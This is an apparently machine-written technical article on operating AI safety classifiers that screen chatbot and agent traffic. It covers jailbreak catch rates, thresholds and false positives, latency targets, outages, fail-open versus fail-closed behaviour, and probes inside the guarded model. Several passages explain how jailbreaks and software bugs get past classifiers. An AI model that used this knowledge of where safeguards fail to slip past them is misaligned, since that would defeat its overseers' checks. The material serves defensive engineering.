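# Running AI safety classifiers as separately monitored services: latency targets, failure procedures, incident response and independent audit

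## What a safety classifier does and how a running service is measured

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether a request to an AI system, or the system's response, falls under a safety policy, and triggers an action if it does. It works alongside a larger model, the guarded model, which writes the answers. The guarded model usually has its own safety training and refuses many harmful requests, but a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, can draw out an answer it would otherwise withhold. Developers add classifiers to catch such cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that when Anthropic tested its own Claude model with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with classifiers.

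The policy is a set of written rules about content. Anthropic generates training examples from lists of what it permits, such as recipes for mustard, and what it forbids, such as recipes for mustard gas. Once a classifier trained this way runs on live traffic, it takes time to answer, it depends on machines that break, and somebody has to notice when it stops working. Engineers who run large websites have terms for these problems, and the terms partly apply to classifiers.

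### The path of a request

When a user sends a chatbot a question about chemistry, the message goes first to an input check. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind Anthropic's account, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe building theirs by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on this one task. According to Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers also examine stored memory, files and web search results that enter the conversation, so a document can trigger a flag even when the question is harmless.

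If the input passes, the guarded model begins its response. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word, and most chat products display each one as it appears. A check that waited for the last token would leave the user looking at an empty screen. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained therefore produces a score at every token, an estimate of how likely the complete response is to be harmful given the part written so far. When a score passes the limit, the system stops the response there. The highest score anywhere in the response decides the matter. With s_t for the score at token t and θ for the limit, the rule is:

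flag the response if max(s_1, s_2, …, s_T) > θ

A long response gives more opportunities for a stray high score than a short one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a type of classifier that uses less compute, and averaged its scores over runs of neighbouring tokens during training so that one odd token would not cause a harmless exchange to be flagged.

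Their newer design also merges the two checks. A single classifier looks at the prompt alone, then at the response in small batches, with the prompt still in view. Some responses look innocent until one reads the question they answer, and a classifier that sees only the output has no way to recognise them. (Some systems also place a cheap classifier in front of a costlier one, which sees only what the cheap one flags.)

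A classifier's flag has no effect until other software acts on it. Sharma and colleagues invited testers to attack an early system, and one appeared to have beaten it completely. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. This is a reason to test the classifier separately from the software that acts on its flags.

The common actions are to allow the content, block it, send the request to a less capable model (fallback), or pass the case to a person. The choice may depend on the subject. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a flag for risky cybersecurity work sends the request to the older Opus 4.8, and a flag for sensitive biology sends it to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Human review is slower, since nobody can read a message in the fraction of a second that a user will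 tolerate. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness, but it did not describe this as a working procedure.

A block by a classifier also differs from a refusal by the guarded model, although Anthropic's API labels both "refusal". Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point developers to an accompanying category field that names the classifier responsible. Unless a team separates the two, its refusal count will combine classifier blocks with the model's own refusals.

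### The threshold and the two kinds of error

The threshold θ is the score above which the classifier flags content. Wherever a team sets it, the classifier will make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on content that should have been allowed, and a miss is a failure to flag content that should have been flagged. The counts below are invented and describe one day with 100,000 requests, of which 100 break the policy, and a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

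| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids the request | 80 (correct flags) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Policy permits the request | 200 (false positives) | 99,700 (correct passes) | 99,900 |
| Total | 280 | 99,720 | 100,000 |

In this table, the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, is 280 in 100,000, or 0.28%. The false positive rate, the share of permitted requests that it flags, is 200 in 99,900, or about 0.2%. The classifier misses 20% of forbidden requests. Of the 280 flagged requests, 200 (71%) were permitted. A classifier with a very low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because permitted requests far outnumber forbidden ones.

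Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other, as a continuation of the same invented example illustrates.

| Threshold | Misses (of 100) | False positives (of 99,900) | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 50 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 200 | 0.28% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.10% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more forbidden requests but adds 150 wrongful flags, or 7.5 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches another 15 and adds 800 wrongful flags, or about 53 for each. Whether the extra catches justify the wrongful flags depends on what a missed request could lead to, so it can't be decided from the table alone. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

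Developers often decide how many false positives they will tolerate before setting thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output checks and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set while staying under certain caps. One cap limited the increase in false positives to 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their first experiments so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat.

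Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in an early prototype, in both its design and its strict thresholds, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version under the same content rules had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. A version with narrower rules, covering only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The threshold accounts for only part of these falls, because the team also lengthened the list of permitted content and varied the training data. Cunningham and colleagues later reached a flag rate of 0.05%, which includes correct flags, in a shadow deployment, where a classifier scores real traffic but nothing acts on the scores. All of these are Anthropic's own measurements.

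### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large computer services working, began at Google, which has published its methods in book form. In Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a service level indicator (SLI) is a carefully defined measure of some aspect of a service, such as how fast it responds. A service level objective (SLO) is the target a team sets for that indicator. An objective becomes a service level agreement only when a contract attaches consequences to missing it.

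Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends writing an indicator as a fraction, the number of good events divided by the number of all events. For a safety classifier this could be:

verdicts returned within 100 ms ÷ requests that should have received a verdict

The denominator, the number of requests, has to be counted on the guarded model's side. Google notes that a server's own log leaves out requests that never reached the server. A classifier's log has the same gap, which matters more here. If a new product feature sends traffic to the guarded model by a route that skips the classifier, the classifier's log won't record that traffic and the indicator will stay at 100%.

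If the team sets an objective of 99.9% over 30 days, the remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure that the objective permits. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is 43.2 minutes, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Teams can also count the budget in requests. In Google's example, a service with 3 million requests in four weeks and a 99.9% objective may fail 3,000 of them, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half the budget. Counting requests suits a service that runs on many machines, since some of them are nearly always working, and *Embracing Risk* gives this as Google's reason for preferring requests to minutes. Counting requests also gives a failure at the busiest hour more weight than one at night.

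Google argues against a target of 100% because change causes more outages than anything else, so a team that may never fail can never update its software. The argument is fairly strong for a classifier, because its owners must keep updating it as people find new jailbreaks. The team can release new versions while it has error budget left, and has a reason to hold back once the budget is used up. The effect of 43 minutes without verdicts depends heavily on whether the system blocks unchecked requests during that time (failing closed) or lets them through (failing open).

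Latency, the time a request takes, needs a measure other than the average. Here are ten invented classifier response times in milliseconds, in order:

31, 33, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 45, 60, 900

The average is 126 ms, which is not close to any of the ten values. Percentiles describe the list better. The 50th percentile, or p50, is the time within which half of the requests finish, which here is the fifth value, 38 ms. Nine of the ten finish within 60 ms, so that is the p90. The p99 must cover at least 99% of requests, and with only ten measurements that means all of them, so it is 900 ms. In practice, a p99 needs thousands of measurements so that one slow request doesn't determine it. The p50 describes the typical user's wait, and the p99 describes the slowest requests. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* similarly warns that when a service has an average latency of 100 ms, 1% of its requests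 may easily take 5 seconds.

### Being up and being right

These measures were developed for services whose failures are mostly visible. Every web response carries a status code. A code of 200 means success, and a server that breaks down typically returns a code in the 500s. Google calls such failures explicit, and calls a failure implicit when the server returns 200 with the wrong content. Simple monitoring at the edge of the system catches most explicit failures, but only end-to-end tests that check the content will find implicit ones.

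Nearly all of a classifier's important failures are implicit. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes a classifier refusal as a successful reply with code 200, "a normal response, not an error". This is reasonable, since a correct block means the system is working as intended. But the worked example in Google's *Implementing SLOs* counts only codes in the 500s as failures, so correct blocks, wrongful blocks and misses would all count as successes. The invented classifier above could answer all 100,000 requests within 50 ms, use none of its error budget, and still make 220 mistakes that day.

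Measuring accuracy instead of availability does not solve this problem. The invented classifier gave the right verdict on 99,780 of 100,000 requests (99.78%). A program that allowed every request would be right 99,900 times (99.9%) and would meet a 99.9% accuracy objective while catching no harmful requests. Misses and false positives need separate indicators, each with its own denominator.

Google advises every team to track correctness, but adds that meeting a target for it is usually not the reliability engineers' job, because correctness tends to depend more on the data than on the infrastructure. Correct verdicts are the whole purpose of a safety classifier, so someone has to be responsible for meeting that target. Google suggests measuring correctness either by feeding in cases with known answers and counting how many come out right, or by judging a sample of real traffic again with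 a slower, more expensive method. Known cases are informative only as far as they resemble real traffic, some of which comes from people looking for whatever the test cases left out. A random sample does resemble real traffic, but it can contain too few misses to be informative. In the invented example, 1,000 requests drawn at random from the 99,720 that the classifier allowed would contain 0.2 misses on average.

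User reports don't make up the difference either. Anthropic asks customers to report requests that its classifiers have wrongly blocked. People who lose work to a false positive have good reason to do so, while someone who gets a forbidden answer has no incentive to report the miss.

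## What it means for a safety classifier to be independent

Users rarely report a classifier's misses, so someone has to look for them. Engineers often propose giving this work to an "independent" team, or making the classifier itself "independent" of the product. The word can mean at least four things, and a team may be independent in one sense but none of the others.

### Four senses of independence

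A classifier has a separate process when it runs as its own program, usually on its own machines, so engineers can restart it or add capacity without touching the guarded model. It has separate metrics when somebody records its verdicts, delays and errors apart from those of the whole product, and alerts go off when these change. It has separate ownership when named people are responsible for it and can stop a release, including one the product team wants. Outside assessment means that people who do not work for the developer test the classifier or inspect its records.

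Each of these can exist without the others. A startup that sends every message to another company's moderation service has a separate process, but the startup may keep no record of the verdicts and may let the programmer who wrote the call set the threshold. A developer can build a classifier into the guarded model and still plot its flag rate on a separate dashboard. A safety team can hold a veto over releases while the classifier runs inside the product's code and writes only to the product's log, though the veto is then hard to use well because the team has only the product's figures. Outside testers can attack a chatbot through its public interface even if the developer has done none of the other things.

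Real systems tend to be independent in some respects and not in others. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Uber runs before and after its customer-facing AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking a ride. The classifier blocks attacks and can also block harmless requests that fall outside an agent's job. It runs on dedicated chips, and its log records each decision with the policy version and the time taken. A human reviewer must approve every new policy before it takes effect. But each agent team manages the list of requests that its agent may accept, so the people whose product the classifier restrains still own part of it.

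Pal and colleagues also warn against reading too much into separate metrics. The team can use a change in the share of blocked requests, or a disagreement between the current policy and a trial version, to decide where to look, but not to determine an error rate.

### The argument for separate operation

The argument for treating a classifier as a service in its own right has three premises and a conclusion:

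1. A classifier is a model, with errors and delays of its own.
2. Figures for the whole product hide those errors and delays.
3. The product team earns credit for speed and few refusals, so it has little reason to look for misses.
4. The classifier therefore needs its own targets and its own owner.

*Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an essay on the engineering blog tianpan.co, makes much of this case. As it notes, a classifier with 8 billion parameters has queues, slow starts and occasional long delays like any other language model. Running the classifier separately can make the delays worse, because every check then has to cross a network. When Uber tried models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, network and serving overhead kept them from reliably answering within 100 ms. The team switched to openly available models on Uber's own infrastructure, where it could choose the hardware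 and its location. The added delay from running a classifier separately therefore depends a good deal on where the other machine is and who runs it.

Whole-product figures can hide a classifier's faults. The essay gives the example of a forty-minute outage in which the main model stayed healthy but a classifier timed out and every request failed. The example names no company and is only an illustration. A rise in the classifier's flag rate would be less obvious. Suppose a product refuses 2% of requests, nearly all because the guarded model declines them. If the classifier's flag rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%, total refusals rise from 2.00% to 2.05%, and probably nobody notices.

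A separate service also adds a point of failure. If the guarded model and the classifier each work 99.9% of the time, fail at unrelated times, and the system blocks unchecked requests, users get an answer only 99.8% of the time. Expected downtime in a 30-day month rises from 43 minutes to about 86.

A classifier that runs inside the product can still cause an outage. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, ran a machine-learning model inside its core proxy, the software that handles each incoming request. The model scored how likely a request was to come from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a database change doubled the size of the model's configuration file, taking it past a fixed limit. The bot module crashed, and the proxy returned errors for all traffic that depended on the module. Most traffic recovered after about three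 hours.

Customers on an older version of the proxy saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero. Any customer who used the score to block bots would have turned away real visitors. A separate process might have contained the crash on the newer proxy, but detecting the problem on the older one would have required a metric on the scores themselves.

A similar failure hit Google Cloud in June 2025. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, it began in Service Control, which manages access to Google's APIs and checks requests against policies such as usage quotas. In its incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted, Google promised to isolate the system's functions and make them fail open, so that requests still go through when a function stops working. Failing open is sensible for quotas, but if a classifier that screens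 for weapons chemistry failed open, users would receive unchecked answers.

The premise about the product team's rewards is harder to test. tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* gives a related reason for a separate owner: the people who write a product's prompts (its standing instructions to the model) test mostly typical cases, while classifiers fail on unusual ones. It recommends giving the classifier a test set that the prompt team cannot tune against. The essay has no data on this point, but the advice is plausible.

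However, a separate team has its own bias. If it is accountable only for missed detections, it can reduce them by lowering the threshold and leave the product team to deal with the false positives. It may also know less about what the product is for. On a benchmark built by Uber, a classifier with only a general description of each agent caught 57.3% of the requests outside the agent's job. With a list of permitted tasks, which had been revised once after a study of errors, it caught 93.5%. Detection of outright attacks rose less, from 92.6% to 97.0%.

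When the team also added a list of forbidden requests, detection of attacks rose further, to 99.2%, but the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. A team responsible only for catching attacks would have counted this as an improvement. In production, Uber centrally maintains a shared list of attack patterns and lets agent teams maintain the permitted tasks. This division seems reasonable as long as one person is responsible for both missed attacks and blocked legitimate messages.

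Running a classifier as a separate process adds network delay and another point of failure. A classifier on its own machines also normally has no access to the guarded model's internals, where both Anthropic and Google have found useful evidence of harmful requests. But the argument is for separate targets and a separate owner, and a team can have both without a separate process.

### A classifier partly inside the model it guards

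As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, the system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. With a_t for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for a constant, its score is:

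score_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

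The version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 works in two stages:

1. While Sonnet 4.5 processes the conversation, the probe scores each token and keeps a running average.
2. If the average stays under a threshold, the response continues and no other classifier examines it.
3. If the average passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
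4. The system combines the two raw scores, before their conversion to the 0–1 scale, as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × second classifier.
5. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses. This happened to 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in a hundred of those that reached the second stage.

The team measured these shares in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, so the refusals were hypothetical. The table compares this design with the previous three. The overhead column shows extra compute on a scale where the previous generation's is 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

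| Design | Compute overhead | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier and output classifier (previous generation) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that sees prompt and response together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap external classifier, then a costlier one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

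A short formula explains the last drop in cost. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of traffic reaches the second stage, then:

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In the design with two external classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Using a probe as the first stage brings c₁ close to zero, and f, the share of traffic passed on, fell to 5.5%. The average is then about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure, as the table shows.

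The final design saved compute but refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives a more favorable comparison, an 87% drop in refusals, by comparing the new 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues measured for the first system. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", while the paper counts all refused queries. The summary's estimate of total added compute is about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the first system.

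The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three designs. If testers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the two external classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 on average, so finding only one is weak evidence of a difference. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but the traffic figures come from Anthropic itself.

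The probe cannot run as a separate process, because the activations it reads exist only where Sonnet 4.5 is running. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a proposal for a free-standing classifier, objects that a probe cannot screen a prompt before the guarded model starts on it, or protect a company that uses several models through other firms' APIs. A probe's weights also fit the activations of only one model, so a new guarded model presumably needs a new probe, and the probe and model teams have to coordinate their releases. The Haiku-based classifier could run elsewhere, but it supplies only part of the final score.

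The probe needs no network connection, but if the second stage went down, the operator would have to decide how to handle about 5.5% of traffic without it.

The system can still have separate metrics. The escalation rate is useful because a sudden change in it could reveal a fault in the probe before the refusal rate changed. Cunningham et al. credit colleagues with monitoring and infrastructure work but do not say who can stop a release. Three outside organisations tested versions of the system: the British and American governments' AI testing bodies (UK AISI and US CAISI) and the research organisation FAR.AI.

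### What a separate process does not guarantee

A classifier that runs on its own machines can still make the same mistakes as the model it guards. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) raises this problem for robots controlled by large AI models. A safety check is less useful when it overlaps with the system it monitors, because both may fail together.

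Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe inside the guarded model agreed less with those of an external classifier than the scores of two external classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with an external classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two external classifiers. The probe therefore added more new information than a second external classifier did. The researchers did not measure how often the probe and the guarded model fail on the same request, which would matter if one attack could fool both.

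Anthropic's publications differ somewhat on that risk. The general summary describes probes as harder to fool, because a model's internal state is difficult for an attacker to manipulate. The earlier *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked. The later testing covered the probe and the external classifier together, so it does not show which view is right.

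The 2025 study comes closest to directly comparing separate and embedded classifiers. The researchers trained both kinds on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The better probes performed about as well as a standalone classifier that used 2% of the guarded model's compute. Retraining a copy of the guarded model's last layer did slightly better than a standalone classifier that used about 25% of that compute. This second method is a compromise between separate and embedded classifiers, because the classifier shares most of the guarded model's computation but engineers can change it without altering what the model writes.

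According to the study, a small standalone classifier can check a prompt in parallel with the guarded model without delaying the first token, but it would lag at least one step behind when checking output. None of the classifiers had faced attackers trying to beat them specifically.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared probes with separate language models at spotting prompts for cyberattacks. The team also combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the remaining prompts to a language model. The combined system made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash checking every prompt alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design. Google has since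 deployed probes in Gemini.

These studies compare detection, compute and, to a lesser extent, delay. No published study appears to compare separate and embedded classifiers on outages or how quickly staff notice a fault, or to measure the effect of giving the classifier its own owner. The case for a separate owner therefore rests on reasoning and on experience with other kinds of service.

### Buying the classifier from a vendor

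A bought moderation service runs separately from the buyer's product, but the vendor controls it. Cloudflare sells one as part of AI Gateway, which sits between an application and the models it uses. The moderation service runs Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. According to Cloudflare's documentation, a check typically adds about 500 ms to a request. If the buyer has set a category of harm to "flag" and the classifier does not respond, the request goes ahead unchecked. The service does not support streaming, so a buyer cannot use it while showing answers as they are generated. Cloudflare supplies Llama Guard "as-is" and holds the customer responsible for the results.

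A vendor may also limit what the buyer can switch off. On Azure, Microsoft runs prompts and responses through a group of classification models alongside the OpenAI models it hosts. Customers can add their own filters, but most customers need special approval to disable the default one, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. This helps prevent a product team from disabling the filter to reduce refusals, but it also means that a hospital or security firm has to wait for permission to fix false positives.

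The two tianpan.co essays describe other risks the buyer takes on. If the vendor promises 99.9% availability and the product blocks unchecked requests, the product cannot promise more than 99.9%. The vendor can also release a new version without notice, which may change the buyer's flag rate overnight even though the buyer's code and traffic stay the same. A buyer that does not track the flag rate could spend days looking for the fault in its own prompts.

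tianpan.co therefore advises buying protection against common harms, such as hate speech or sexual content, where the vendor sees far more traffic than any one customer. A company should build its own checks where a mistake would be serious and specific to its business, such as whether an AI agent may issue a refund. For the part it buys, it needs its own labelled test cases, which it runs against the service on a schedule.

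This gives the buyer separate metrics, and the buyer can appoint an owner to watch them. But that owner has no authority over the vendor's releases. If a new version is worse, the owner can change whatever settings the vendor offers, add another classifier, or find a different vendor.

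## Setting latency targets for the slowest requests

The owner of a classifier, whether the company built it or bought it, has to decide how long the rest of the system may wait for a verdict. The average wait is a poor guide. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) timed seven versions of a small classifier that screens prompts. The version with the lowest average took 53 ms, but half of its requests finished within 41 ms and 99% within 326 ms (its p99). A version with a lower average can also have a higher p99. A version using gradient boosting averaged 70 ms and one using a random forest averaged 194 ms, yet the random forest had the lower p99, 423 ms against 464 ms. The test had only 100 prompts, so each p99 depends on one or two requests, and a second run might well reverse the order.

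Both Uber and the Reflex-Guard team aim for 100 ms. Dean and Barroso (2013), citing work from 1991, write in *The Tail at Scale* that responses within 100 ms feel more fluid to users than slower ones. But the user also waits for the guarded model, so a classifier that takes that long uses up the whole 100 ms before the answer begins.

### What a p99 target commits a team to

A p99 target of 100 ms leaves an error budget of 1%, so up to 100,000 of 10 million monthly requests may take longer. The target doesn't limit how much longer, so those requests could take 101 ms or a minute. Adding a second target, such as 99.9% within 500 ms, reduces the number of requests with no time limit to at most 10,000 a month.

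Google's advice to write an indicator as a fraction is especially useful here because teams can add up counts from different machines and hours, but they can't average percentiles. Suppose one machine handles 9,900 requests with a p99 of 80 ms, and another handles 100 requests with a p99 of 2,000 ms. The average of the two p99s is 1,040 ms, which describes neither machine nor the service as a whole.

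A stricter percentile also requires more hardware. Uber set a p90 target of under 100 ms per call to its classifier, based on a fixed share of the application's total processing time. Pal and colleagues tested the classifier on a single accelerator, a chip for running AI models, at rates from 5 to 50 requests a second. The p90 stayed between 57 and 61 ms throughout, but the p99 rose from 76.77 ms to 104.15 ms and crossed 100 ms at 30 requests a second.

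Suppose a product with the same classifier receives 600 requests a second at its busiest. Twelve accelerators, each handling 50 requests a second, are enough to meet the p90 target. Keeping the p99 under 100 ms takes more than 20, because each accelerator has to stay below 30 requests a second. Both figures assume the load spreads evenly, which it rarely does.

### Several checks in a row

Most conversations involve more than one check. If each check exceeds its limit with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n checks is slow is:

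P(at least one slow check) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to limits set at three percentiles.

| Checks in a row | Limit at p90 | Limit at p99 | Limit at p99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

The second row represents a chat turn with one input check and one output check. The last row represents an AI agent that makes 100 checked calls to finish a task. With a p99 limit, about 63% of such tasks include at least one slow check. For 99% of these tasks to finish without a slow check, each check would have to stay within its limit 99.99% of the time. Dean and Barroso made the same point about services that run across many servers, where even rare delays affect a significant fraction of requests.

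Slow checks are seldom independent, because an agent's consecutive calls may all be slow during a busy minute. If one check in 100 is still slow on average, this clustering means that fewer than 63% of tasks include a slow check, but those tasks are delayed more.

Nor can a team find the p99 of a whole sequence by adding up the p99s of its stages. Here are two invented cases, each with two independent checks in a row:

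| Each check takes | p99 of each check | Sum of the two p99s | Actual p99 of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms, or 500 ms in 0.8% of cases | 20 ms | 40 ms | 520 ms |
| 20 ms, or 300 ms in 2% of cases | 300 ms | 600 ms | 320 ms |

In the first case, slow checks are too rare to affect either p99, but about 1.6% of pairs contain one, which is enough to raise the pair's p99 to 520 ms. In the second case, both checks are slow in only 0.04% of pairs, so the sum of their p99s is far too high. The sum would be correct if the same requests slowed both checks, as very long prompts might. The team therefore has to time the whole sequence as well as each check.

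According to Dean and Barroso, eliminating every cause of slow requests is impractical, especially on machines that several programs share, so they recommend software that tolerates slow parts. One method is to send the same request to a second machine and use whichever reply comes first. *Doing Redundant Work to Speed Up Distributed Queries* (2012), a blog post about databases, describes this as trading extra load for a much shorter tail. If the system sends the second copy only when the first has taken longer than the p95, load rises by about 5%. The method suits a classifier fairly well, because judging a prompt twice does no harm. It helps when one machine is busy or faulty, but a prompt that is slow because of its length will be slow on both machines.

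### Defining the indicator

Two teams can get very different latencies for the same classifier if they start and stop timing at different points, so a full definition of latency has to specify those points, among other things.

The latency measurement should start when the product has the complete text to be checked and end when the product receives the verdict. This includes network time, which Uber's load test left out. If the classifier also explains its verdict, the measurement should end at the verdict, because the product can act on that and log the explanation later. For example, FutureAGI's Protect classifier gives a pass or fail label and then a written reason. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reports a median of 65 ms and a p99 of 77 ms for the label on text inputs, compared with 653 ms and 1,100 ms when the explanation is included.

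A request that arrives at a busy machine has to wait. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports that a small classifier took about 20 ms per request when it handled one request at a time. With many requests arriving at once, the same model on the same type of graphics chip (GPU) had a median latency of 480 ms and a 99th-percentile latency (p99) of 900 ms, at 193.6 requests a second.

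Multiplying the arrival rate by the time each request spends in the system gives the number of requests in the system. Using the median as a stand-in for the average:

193.6 requests per second × 0.48 seconds ≈ 93 requests

So at any moment about 93 requests were waiting or in progress. The server also grouped requests into batches of up to 64, which lets it handle more per second but makes some requests wait for others. Testing one request at a time measures only the model's speed and leaves out the delays users experience under load. The latency indicator therefore has to include time in the queue, and the team has to test at the request rate it expects at the busiest hour.

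**Input length.** A classifier has to read the whole prompt before judging it, so long prompts take longer. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts at Uber, 85.7% had fewer than 1,000 tokens. A p99 latency measured on such traffic would be an underestimate for a product that summarises contracts, which involves long prompts. Reporting p99 latency separately for short, medium and long inputs avoids this problem.

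Uber's system rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens before it reaches the accelerator, so that a few very long prompts don't delay other requests. It rejected 2.1% of the prompts in the sample. Counting these as failures would limit the success rate to 97.9%, making a 99% objective impossible to meet. If the team counted them as fast replies instead, the service would look faster than it is.

The simplest solution is to leave rejected inputs out of the latency indicator and count them against coverage, the share of in-scope traffic that receives a verdict before the system releases anything. Requests that the classifier accepts but never answers should count as late, because leaving them out would improve the latency figures whenever the service breaks down. In one test by Minko and colleagues, an older model returned errors for 12.95% of requests.

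With these choices, the indicator becomes:

verdicts that reached the product within the limit ÷ requests that the classifier accepted

### Before, alongside or after generation

A classifier's delay matters only when something else is waiting for its result. In a hypothetical chat product, the guarded model takes 600 ms to produce its first token and 20 ms for each one after that, so a 500-token answer takes 10.58 seconds. The table shows when the user first sees text.

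| Position of the check | Check takes 100 ms | Check takes 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | 0.70 s | 1.10 s |
| Alongside generation | 0.60 s | 0.60 s |
| After the complete answer | 10.68 s | 11.08 s |

An input check that runs before generation adds its full delay to every request. When the check runs alongside generation instead, the product sends the prompt to the classifier and the guarded model together and shows nothing until the verdict arrives. The user waits for whichever takes longer, so the check adds delay only when its verdict takes more than 600 ms, well above the 326 ms p99 in the Reflex-Guard test.

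Running the input check alongside generation wastes some computing on prompts that the classifier then blocks, and it is risky for agents. The service can discard a chatbot's unfinished answer, but an agent may already have sent an email or charged a card. Pal and colleagues rule out running either of Uber's two checks alongside the agent. A possible compromise is to let the agent plan while the check runs but not act until the verdict arrives.

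Many classifiers that check a model's answer, including Meta's Llama Guard, judge the finished text, so the product must either hold back the whole answer or show unchecked text. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) uses the term "exposure window" for the time during which unsafe text may already be on the screen. Removing the text afterwards doesn't help much if the user has already read or copied it.

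### Checking text as it appears

A classifier that checks streamed text has to work as fast as the guarded model writes. If the classifier needs time c to judge each token and the guarded model needs time g to write one, the ratio is:

r = c ÷ g

When r is below 1, the classifier judges each token before the next one appears, but when r is above 1, it falls further behind as the answer goes on. At r = 1.5, the guarded model has written about 150 tokens by the time the classifier has judged 100.

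Kavumba and colleagues measured this ratio for several streaming classifiers, including their own, StreamGuard. Average verdict times ranged from 2.4 to 9.5 ms. The ratio ranged from 0.243 to 0.969 with a guarded model of 8 billion parameters, and from 0.024 to 0.096 with one of 70 billion parameters, which generated text about ten times more slowly. All of the classifiers kept up on average, but a ratio of 0.969 leaves almost no room for a slow verdict, so the classifier would sometimes fall behind and take a long time to catch up.

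The ratio also leaves out network delay. A constant delay lets extra text through, though it doesn't make the classifier fall further and further behind. More text gets through when the guarded model is faster. If each verdict arrives 100 ms after its token, a model that writes a token every 10 ms will have shown about ten more tokens by then, and one that takes 100 ms per token will have shown one.

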